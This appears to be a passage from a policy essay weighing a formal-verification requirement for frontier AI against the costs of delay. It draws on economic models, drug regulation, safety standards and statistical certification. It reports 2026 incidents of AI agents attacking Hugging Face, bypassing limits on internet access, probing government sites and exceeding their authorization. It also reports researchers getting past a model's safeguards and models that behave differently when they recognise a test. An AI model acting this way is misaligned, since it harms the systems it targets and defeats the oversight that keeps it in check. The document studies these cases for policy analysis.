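Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the lead among models changed hands after a median of about seven weeks. A developer that waited a year while its rivals did not could therefore expect the lead to change about seven times before it released its own model. This gives developers a strong reason to resist a national rule. If every developer in the world waited equally long, none would fall behind the others, but all their customers would be using year-old models.

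The factor of eight is a rough guide at best. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, and a model that can handle tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as useful. The rule would probably also slow the doubling, because developers pay for new models partly with sales of old ones and increasingly use their own models for research. The gap between approved and unapproved systems would then be smaller than eightfold, but only because the newest systems would be worse than without the rule.

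### When would a delay be worth it?

A simple calculation shows how much safety a delay has to buy. Let D be the number of people who die each year, f the share of those deaths that AI would prevent, N the world population, and T the length of the delay in years. The delay costs f·D·T lives. If it reduces the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by Δp, it saves Δp·N lives on average. So the delay is worth it if

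Δp > f·D·T/N.

About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of about 8.2 billion. If AI would prevent 10% of those deaths, a one-year delay costs 6 million lives. It breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6 million / 8.2 billion, or about 0.07 percentage points. Other assumptions give the following thresholds, in percentage points:

| Length of delay | AI prevents 1% of deaths | AI prevents 10% | AI prevents 50% |
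|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 1 year | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 5 years | 0.04 | 0.37 | 1.8 |
| 20 years | 0.15 | 1.5 | 7.3 |

These thresholds apply to the fall in risk that the delay causes, not to the total risk, so even someone who thinks AI has a few percent chance of killing everyone can't assume that a delay meets them. If a model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe now and would still have a 5% chance in a year, waiting a year achieves nothing. If waiting a year would cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, it is worth it under the 10% assumption. A year spent proving something irrelevant to the catastrophe is therefore wasted, however dangerous the model is.

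The calculation assumes that AI's benefits arrive T years later but are otherwise unchanged. The result is about the same if the benefits build up slowly. If AI took ten years after release to go from preventing no deaths to preventing 10% of them, a one-year delay would lead to about 600,000 more deaths a year for ten years, which is still 6 million. If only one developer has to wait, f should include only the deaths that its model would prevent and other available models would not. For most new models, that is probably far below 10%.

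Counting lives equally also makes delay look worse than counting years of life would, because most people who die in a given year are old. If the people AI would save had 10 years left on average, compared with 40 for the whole population, the one-year threshold would fall to about 0.02 percentage points.

Other omissions make delay look better than it is. The formula leaves out benefits other than longer lives, such as higher incomes. It also assumes that nothing gets worse during the wait, although a less careful developer might ignore the rule and take the lead. In that case Δp could be negative, and no delay, however short, would be worthwhile.

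### Counting people who don't exist yet

The formula counts only people alive today. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the effect of counting future people too. He estimates that a civilization spread across the nearby galaxies could support enough people that each second of delay in settling them loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives, which seems to be an overwhelming reason for speed.

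Bostrom concludes that, for someone who wants to maximize the total number of good lives, a delay of a few years hardly matters compared with even a tiny change in the risk of extinction. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, and raising the chance of having that future at all by one percentage point gains as much.

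If extinction would prevent 800 billion future lives as well as ending the 8.2 billion current ones, the break-even threshold for a one-year delay falls about a hundredfold, to 0.0007 percentage points.

Some people hold a "person-affecting" view, on which failing to create happy people is not a loss because our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom notes that they must weigh the risk that people die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age before advanced technology can save them.

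Counting future generations is also a weaker argument for a verification requirement than it may seem. The side effects of waiting then matter much more, even though the time lost by waiting becomes almost irrelevant. Even a slight increase in the chance that a reckless government built superintelligence first would outweigh any number of years saved or lost.

### Bostrom's case for a short pause

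In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom examines the person-affecting view. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and aging that kill most of them.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure is the life expectancy of someone who always has the same annual risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old today. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

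(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

Average life expectancy can hide a high risk of immediate death, though. Even with a 90% chance that everyone would die immediately, average remaining life would be 140 years. Bostrom accepts that most people wouldn't take a coin flip between death and doubling their remaining years. His later models give less weight to extra years in an already long life, which leads to more cautious conclusions.

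Assuming that the risk falls as safety research advances, the best delay in most cases is no more than a few years. Very slow progress favors launching early, because waiting reduces the risk only slightly. If progress is very fast, the wait should also be short, because the risk soon becomes low.

One simplification biases these results toward an earlier launch. Bostrom turns a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. The actual rate is about 0.75%, because the world's population is fairly young. If a system has a 20% risk and only the chance of living to see a successful launch counts, a one-year wait has to cut the risk to about 18% to be worthwhile at a death rate of 2.5%, but only to 19.4% at the actual rate. The simplification matters less for delays of several decades, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as the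 young grow old.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they deploy it, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore often favors developing it quickly and pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." A verification requirement would also put the delay between development and deployment.

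In Bostrom's model, the pause ends when waiting is no longer worth it, whether or not anyone has a proof. In one version, developers run a new safety test each time their work has reduced the risk by a fifth. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails such a test 20% of the time. If the risk stayed fixed, that system would pass five tests in a row about 33% of the time, compared with 59% for a system with a 10% risk and almost never for one with an 80% risk. The tests are therefore good at identifying very dangerous systems but bad at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Even so, the best policy in the model is to launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. A strict verification requirement would rule out that policy because passing tests, however many, does not prove that a system is safe.

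Some people who worry about AI have responded with hostility to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's support for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic argues that its calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems and that people will quote it to support acceleration anyway. A respondent defends the person-affecting view as one part of a broader moral outlook. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't imply any particular policy.

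### How much risk is economic growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones asks a related question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). His answer depends mainly on γ, a number that represents how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Doubling someone's consumption makes an extra dollar half as valuable to them when γ is 1, and a quarter as valuable when γ is 2.

Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The highest risk worth taking is then:

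| γ | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones considers γ values of at least 2 more plausible. With γ at 2, even AI that immediately made everyone infinitely rich would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much good money can do. But longer lives are measured in the same units as extinction risk, so their value doesn't diminish in the same way.

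Jones also finds that caring more about the future can justify *more* risk if AI extends lives. In one example where AI brings infinite wealth and halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This doesn't contradict *Astronomical Waste*, because Jones compares AI now with no AI ever. Future generations would lose a great deal if AI never extended lives, but almost nothing if it did so a few years later. Concern for them is therefore a reason to accept a long delay but to worry about a permanent one.

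A rule that waits for methods nobody has invented may turn out to be permanent. Bostrom lists this among many ways a pause could go wrong. He also lists companies filling in forms instead of reducing risks, governments exempting their armed forces, and computing power building up during the pause, which would make progress explosive when it ends.

Jones leaves temporary delays out of his model, though he acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds pauses, and after correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some cases. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is a reason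 not to let a developer decide alone when its system is safe enough.

### Learning by waiting or by using

AI may also do damage short of extinction that people can't easily undo. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might be harmful. In their model, each industry can switch to AI and become more productive. If a disaster then reveals that AI is harmful, some of the industries that switched can't switch back. Schools, in their example, may be unable to stop using chatbots even after it's clear that students are learning less.

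Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that AI is harmful. In one example, the initial probability that AI is harmful is 20%, and if it is, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The best policy in this example is to start with the industries where AI could do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

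Acemoglu and Lensman find that a more useful technology should spread more slowly. They assume that AI does more damage when it is more capable, so faster growth means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short wait matters less. The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) states this result on the condition that the damage is large.

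They also assume that people learn about AI's harms at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters. If people discover harms only by using the technology, they learn nothing about them by waiting.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 4 in each period. Using it for one period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so a cautious government might refuse. But if the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, the government can stop if it is and continue if it isn't. Counting the second period at 90% of its value, the total is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.43, so trying it is worthwhile. If the government can't stop, the total is −0.2 × 1.9 = −0.38, and full adoption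 is a mistake.

Unusually, a proof provides information about a system without exposing anyone to it, so it is most valuable where harm is irreversible. But it shows only that the system meets its specification, as the developers of LOCK found. If AI's worst harms are ones that nobody has thought to specify, regulators could wait a long time for a proof and still know little more about those harms than before.

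*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial. If a trial is needed, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. This works only if a limited trial can't itself cause a catastrophe.

### What happened when medicines needed approval

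Drug regulation is the best-studied example of making companies wait for approval. Before 1962, a company in the United States could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected to its safety within a set time. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to show that their drugs worked and to wait for FDA approval before selling them.

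In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman reported that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 US drug amendments. He attributed most of the fall to the amendments, and estimated that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it also fell in countries without the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tested this in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries, but further in the United States. This suggests that regulation was one cause of the decline but not the only one. Peltzman's estimate is also hard to apply to rare disasters, since a few years without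 another thalidomide provide little evidence of how many the law prevented.

From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA accepted deadlines for its reviews in return. Approval times fell by about half over the next decade. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from earlier access, and lost at most about 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

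However, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of their data. If the finding is right, a regulator could get much of the benefit by hiring reviewers without setting deadlines.

Drug regulators also have a reason to be slower than they should be. Newspapers name the people harmed by a drug that regulators approved, but nobody can say which patients would have lived if a good drug had come out sooner. An AI regulator would probably face the same pressure.

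The drug studies suggest that approval rules can cause many deaths and that governments can shorten some delays cheaply, but they can't show whether a verification requirement would be worth it. A company can usually recall a dangerous drug, and even a terrible one doesn't kill everyone. More importantly, companies know how to run clinical trials, and thousands of drugs have passed them, whereas a regulator that required a mathematical proof of safety would have approved none of those drugs.

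### What happened in 2026

Several frontier models were delayed in 2026, but none of the delays were for formal verification. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order didn't give details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days, and access returned the next day.

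The concern was a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that weaker models already available could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the new filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and this continues after the suspension. Anthropic had an interest in making the order look unnecessary, although it reports that government researchers agreed its safeguards were very strong.

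At one doubling every four months, 18 days is a lag of about 11%. It is also over a third of the time a leading model typically stays ahead. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, so they lost only the improvement Fable 5 offered over those. Some of the cost came from the order's suddenness. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns developers and their customers that they may now need ways to check users' nationality. A rule with a published timetable would at least let companies plan.

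OpenAI chose to delay its own work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it announced a much broader pause covering training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models. Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that had bypassed limits on internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

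On September 28, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. This looks like a delay that the break-even formula favors, since OpenAI had a specific fault to work on. Customers lost whatever GPT-6.1 would have added to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release on September 3.

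Nobody appears to have measured how much the public lost from any of these delays, or how much risk the delays removed. The delays do show that companies and governments will hold back valuable models for weeks at a time, but a verification requirement for frontier models would mean holding them back for years.

### Who would pay for the delay

A delay would hurt some people more than others. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have the most to lose from waiting, because they may not live to see the benefits. Poor people also have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose if it goes wrong. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about the poor, because higher consumption is worth more to them. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore favor shorter delays.

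These people wouldn't necessarily choose more risk. An old person may care more about her grandchildren's safety than about her own chance of a cure. People in poor countries might also be harmed by a worldwide rule whose terms they had little say in.

Delaying release would also harm people who defend computer systems, though in a different way. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and Anthropic had given it only to a small group of trusted partners for finding and fixing security flaws. The suspension cut off their access too. The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26, but others had to wait longer.

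Suppose a hospital wants to use a new model to find holes in its software, while criminals look for the same holes with an older or stolen model. A verification requirement would make the hospital wait but not the criminals, so the hospital would be less safe during the delay than without the rule, even if the new model is dangerous in other hands. The regulator could let trusted defenders use the model early, as the US government did with Mythos 5, but this would put an unverified system in organizations where a failure could do serious damage.

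## Would the rule exclude systems not yet conceived?

Every method of proof works only on certain kinds of system, so a rule that names a method also limits which designs can reach the market. Suppose regulators require the developer of a delivery robot to submit a proof about a neural network with fixed weights, because those are the networks verifiers can handle at the time. A later robot adjusts its weights every night based on what it learned that day. It may be safer than any approved robot, but its developer can't submit the required proof.

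The objection is that a verification requirement would exclude today's frontier models, since nobody can prove much about how they behave. It would also exclude future designs for which no proof method exists yet. Such a design may have a proof that researchers haven't learned to find, or one that the rule doesn't accept. This problem is separate from the mathematical result that some safe programs have no proof at all.

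Nobody can directly test whether the rule would exclude systems not yet conceived. The best evidence available is what happened with several older rules for computers whose writers failed to foresee later technology.

### The Orange Book and networks

The Orange Book, the US security criteria of 1983, was written for a large computer with many users at text terminals. It didn't cover access to networks, according to Smith. LOCK, a research system designed for the book's top grade, took the same form. It had no windows or graphics, and its designers assumed they could add networking later. They added the standard internet protocols in 1992, five years into the project, using their company's research money.

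The grades bundled proofs with the military's classification rules, so careful proofs alone couldn't earn a product a high grade. Faigin (2013), in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, argues that these preset packages worked well only for monolithic operating systems. The later Common Criteria let people choose features and level of assurance separately. Faigin thinks this change also had a drawback, because the old packages were well thought out and the new criteria no longer spelled out some basics, such as protecting login data.

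The Orange Book is weaker evidence for the objection than it first appears. The government published a supplement on networks in 1987, the year LOCK began, so the criteria covered networks five years before LOCK could use a network. LOCK's security architecture later became the basis of Sidewinder, a commercial internet firewall. Buyers could also ignore the Orange Book. If it had been compulsory, officials would have had to either ban networked computers until the supplement came out or allow them unchecked.

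### An industrial standard from 2010

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Engineers follow it worldwide, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022). They first work out how much the system must reduce risk, on a scale of four safety integrity levels. They then consult lists showing which techniques are recommended or advised against at each level.

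The standard's 2010 edition has an entry for artificial intelligence. It recommends against using AI at every level except the lowest, where it takes no position, as the chip maker Analog Devices explains in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. But the entry is about using AI to predict and correct faults, and *AI at work* (2021) notes that the standard doesn't consider learning systems at all. The entry therefore gave no advice on using a neural network to help a robot recognize people. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that keeping machine learning out of safety functions has held back safety concepts for mobile robots, which commonly depend on it.

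In 2024 the international standards bodies published a technical report on the problem. Its Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), sorts AI into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and check it using existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards fall short, but engineers can identify extra methods to fill the gap.
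- **Class III:** nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

Class III is an official version of the category the objection describes. The technical report also rates formal verification as "hardly possible for the whole AI system". It accepts learning during use only where the AI can't affect the safety function. For example, a factory robot could keep learning to pick up parts faster if a separate, fixed system stops it whenever someone comes near.

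A third edition of IEC 61508 is in preparation. The draft scope of its first part, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers Class I, and also Class II if developers meet additional requirements. The draft scope of the software part also mentions Class III, but BSI's wording leaves it unclear how a developer could comply. The vote on the first part closes on November 13, 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). By then the 2010 edition will be about 16 years old, and in that time neural networks have moved from research laboratories into everyday products.

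Even the 2024 technical report may not fit some designs that were already old when it came out. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, discusses a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s. A neural network adjusted its controls in flight so that the pilot could fly normally even after losing some of the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The technical report describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that consults it, for example to make a prediction. NASA's network was instead part of a continuous loop that sent commands to the aircraft. Ladkin concludes that the report's analysis doesn't apply to such systems.

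He may overstate the mismatch, since the technical report gives prediction only as an example. But if experts writing about AI can overlook a design from 20 years earlier, they are unlikely to account for designs nobody has invented yet.

### Systems that learn after approval

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, is admitting AI in stages. EASA (2026) distinguishes systems that assist people (Level 1), systems that act under human oversight (Level 2), and systems that operate with little or no human intervention (Level 3). Its first proposed rules, from November 2025, cover Levels 1 and 2 and include supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). They exclude systems that keep learning while in use and systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to *Christmas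 Challenge*, a post on an aviation blog.

In June 2026, EASA proposed guidance covering Level 3 and more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Guidance tells developers what evidence to prepare, though it doesn't approve any system. The agency wants evidence that a system works safely within its declared conditions, including robustness tests, and it wants operators to watch for declining performance after approval. It doesn't require a mathematical proof for every system.

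In December 2022, Congress amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might get permission to retrain a program that looks for tumors in scans, as long as the new version still finds at least 95% of the tumors in a fixed test set.

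A verification requirement could work similarly. The developer of the robot that learns every night could prove that its software will install new weights only after a checker has accepted a proof that they have the required property. The regulator would approve this procedure once, and the approval would cover networks that don't exist yet. This would work only for properties that a verifier can prove overnight, such as bounds on the output of a small network.

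### Delayed, never funded, or outside the rule

Some designs are lawful but reach the market late. Stoppa (2025) writes in *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* that novel aircraft engines and energy sources have exposed a lack of flexibility in aviation certification. The makers of such an engine can still seek approval, but they and the regulator may first have to work out which evidence would count.

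Other designs may never get funding because investors doubt that regulators will approve them. A company that wanted to develop NASA's idea into a controller that learns during airline flights would have little reason to start, because the controller would fall under both exclusions in the proposed European rules. Such cases are hard to count, and so the effect is easy to overlook or exaggerate, because abandoned ideas leave few records and companies drop projects for many reasons.

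A design can also escape a rule by falling outside its definitions. Europe's standard for railway software restricts AI in safety functions, and a draft amendment from April 2026, which iTeh Standards reproduces in *Railway Applications*, keeps those restrictions because methods for checking AI are still immature. But the amendment also clarifies that the table of restrictions doesn't directly apply to tools engineers use to write software. An AI model could therefore help write the code for a signaling system, even though it could not easily be part of that system. This is reasonable as long as engineers check the code.

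A similar gap could be much more serious in a rule for powerful AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want developers to turn what neural networks have learned into conventional programs. A rule that covers only systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation might not apply to such a program, because nobody trained the program itself. The rule would then hold back neural networks while allowing the release of equally capable programs.

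### Ways to keep the rule open

Legislators could specify the result they want and leave the method to developers. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* proposes moving in this direction by replacing fixed lists of techniques with something like the safety cases that Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted. But someone would still have to decide what evidence is good enough.

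Suppose the law allows a delivery robot to cause a serious injury at most once in 100 million hours. If the robot's true rate is exactly at that limit, the chance that it causes no serious injury in n hours is about

e^(−n/100,000,000).

The developer would need about 300 million hours without a serious injury to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. A fleet of 10,000 robots would have to drive nonstop for more than three years to reach that total, and a software update could mean starting again. No such trial is possible for a system that might kill everyone, so an outcome-based rule for rare disasters would still have to rely on proofs or expert judgment.

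Regulators could instead accept any proof that passes an approved checker, whatever method the developer used to find it. Since general-purpose checkers such as Lean can check proofs in most of mathematics, the inventor of a new kind of system could invent a new way to verify it without waiting for a committee to add the method to a list. This would remove much of the bias toward existing designs, but it wouldn't help with systems that people can't describe exactly. If someone built a computer partly from living nerve cells, for example, there would be no complete list of weights for the proof to cover.

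A verification requirement applies only to deployment, so research could continue without proofs, as it did for driverless cars. Ladkin recounts that no vehicle finished DARPA's first desert race, in 2004. A year later, five vehicles completed a 212-kilometer course, and in 2007 six completed a 96-kilometer course in simulated city traffic. Nobody had to prove these vehicles safe first, because developers could test them away from people.

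Research doesn't always stay in such places, though. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a public road in Arizona. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also part of a test. Some campaigners therefore want to restrict research as well. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would have countries penalize researchers who work in prohibited areas of AI, so new designs in those areas would never get far enough to need a proof.

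An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the rule. If the AI entry in IEC 61508 had lapsed after five years, experts would have had to revisit it in 2015. But a review can reach the same conclusion, as the draft railway amendment shows. An expiry date would also be risky in a treaty, because a country that wanted to release a dangerous system could refuse to renew the rule.

Finally, a rule could require proofs only about the ordinary software around a model. The proof for the speed limiter, for example, already covers models nobody has thought of. The 2024 technical report includes a similar approach, in which a supervising function keeps an AI system within safe limits. EASA reasons similarly about AI tools, which may not need their own approval if someone independently checks all their output.

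This version of the rule excludes almost no systems, but it prevents only harms that simple software can recognize and block. A speed limiter can't detect a child in front of the robot. In Arizona, the Uber car detected the woman, but its software kept reclassifying her in the five seconds before the collision.

### Exclusion as the purpose

Supporters can accept all this and reply that the rule is meant to exclude systems nobody can assess. EASA takes a similar view when it insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations." Few passengers would want to fly in an aircraft whose controller was approved only because it was too new to evaluate. On this view, a developer with a new design should also develop a way to show that it is safe.

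But keeping a new system out can also lead to deaths. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost all its flight controls, and its crew steered with the engines alone until it crashed at Sioux City, Iowa. NASA later worked on computer systems to help pilots in such emergencies. EASA accepts that some AI applications could improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't. If a rule bars a system because its failure could be catastrophic, people may have to keep using an older one whose failure would be just as bad.

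Accident records could help show whether the exclusion is justified for ordinary products. If some countries admit a kind of system that others exclude, researchers can compare its record with that of the approved alternatives. A similar or better record would suggest that exclusion deprives people of useful products for little gain in safety, while a worse one would support the rule. Data on how long excluded designs typically wait would also help. EASA took seven months from its first proposed rules to draft guidance on reinforcement learning, whereas the industrial standard's advice on AI has been in place since 2010.

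A worldwide rule would make this comparison impossible, because no country could admit the excluded systems. Regulators could preserve some of the evidence by allowing limited trials where people can recover from a failure, such as a delivery robot on a closed site. They couldn't safely test a system that might cause a global catastrophe this way, so they would have to choose a default without that evidence. I think exclusion is the better default for such a system, because people can reverse a mistaken exclusion as long as they can still change the rule.

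## What could be required short of a proof?

Short of a proof of safety, governments can require tests before deployment, a statistical limit on how often a system fails, a safety case, an outside audit, or a license that depends on some mix of these. None of the five requires a complete mathematical description of the system, so developers of frontier models can at least attempt them all.

| Requirement | Evidence it demands | What it can miss | Time it takes | Systems it shuts out |
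|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Results on chosen test cases | Failures nobody tested for, and systems that behave differently in tests | Days to months | Those that fail a test |
| Statistical certification | Enough random trials to limit the failure rate | Attackers, and conditions the trials left out | Minutes for a small network, many years for very rare failures | Those whose real conditions of use nobody can sample |
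| Safety case | A structured argument with evidence of any kind | Dangers that both its writers and its reviewers overlook | As long as the slowest piece of evidence, plus updates | Those whose developers can't make a convincing argument |
| Outside audit | Access to records, tests or the model itself | Anything outside the auditor's access or instructions | Days for a narrow check, longer for a broad one | None, unless the findings are binding |
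| Licensing | Whatever the regulator's criteria specify | Whatever that evidence misses | Time to gather the evidence, plus the regulator's review | Everything the regulator hasn't approved |

### What tests can settle

Dijkstra's point about bugs also applies to AI models, because a test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous but not that it never will. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which slight changes to the format of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5% to 20%.

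One weakness of testing is that developers in a hurry can make it as short as they like. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. By its own account, the company has since changed course. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. A model now needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, and OpenAI says its new requirements slow down releases.

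Requiring tests would rule out almost no designs in advance, because a tester only has to run the system. A delivery robot that adjusts its weights every night could take the same test as any other robot, though the result might no longer hold after the next adjustment.

### How many trials are enough?

Statistics can turn a series of successful tests into a limit on the failure rate. Suppose each trial of a robot fails with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit with 95% confidence is the value of p that would make such a run only 5% likely:

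(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the robot fails less than about once in 1,000 trials. Showing that it fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million in total, with no further failures, to support the same limit.

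A computer that runs ten trials a second would finish three million in three and a half days. If a person spent a minute judging each result, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A robot that fails on average once in a million trials would still have a 5% chance of completing all three million without a failure.

The trials also have to match the real conditions of use. Three million runs down the same dry street provide little evidence about driving in snow. Even realistic trials can understate the failure rate under attack, because someone who finds the one request in a million that causes a failure can send it every time.

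### A framework for statistical certification

Levy and Perl want to build this kind of evidence into law. In the first stage of their framework, a regulator sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions that the certificate covers. In the second, the developer estimates the failure rate by sampling, and the system passes only if the upper limit of the estimate is no higher than the regulator's maximum. They separate the stages because engineers can measure a failure rate but have no special authority to decide which rate society should accept.

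Their example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. The developer takes a picture that the network labels correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for instance by simulating glare or a scratched lens. For each copy, the developer records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the developer can use it to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong label. The developer repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

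The regulator can also give each condition a share of the total risk. Suppose 1% of the camera's uses are in glare, and it fails once in 10,000 uses in glare and once in a million uses otherwise. Glare then contributes 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one failure per million total uses, about as much as all other conditions combined.

This method doesn't need the model's weights, so an outside body could repeat the check after each update. On collision-avoidance networks with 300 units, which are small enough to compute an exact answer, its estimates were within 1% of that answer and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

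The framework is much less convincing for very rare failures. Levy and Perl use a limit of one in a billion, borrowed from aviation, and calculate the margin for error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample's average may be from the true one. For a margin t and a probability α of being wrong, it requires

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

samples. A margin of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 trillion samples, compared with three million under the 3/n rule. A margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence takes 2.3 billion billion, which would last about 73,000 years at a million samples a second. Levy and Perl concede that the formula is conservative and could keep out systems that are safe enough, but they don't work out these numbers.

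The bell curve has a similar problem. A one-in-a-billion event is about six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand samples will almost never include one. Those samples can show that the curve fits near the average, but the certificate depends on whether it also fits six standard deviations away.

For language models, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, even after a mathematical adjustment. In one check with altered letters, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but without the bell curve they have no formal guarantee. Levy and Perl present the braking example as a proof of concept, and no real braking system has yet received such a certificate. They also exclude deliberate attacks and conditions outside the agreed range.

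### Systems that recognize a test

A capable AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and may then behave differently than it would in real use. When that happens, running more trials doesn't make the results representative. Tests of a worn brake don't have this problem, because the brake fails as often on a test track as on a street.

Suppose a model recognizes a share r of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, while in the remaining tests it behaves as it would in real use. After n trials without a failure, the 95% limit on its real failure rate is

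3 / (n × (1 − r)).

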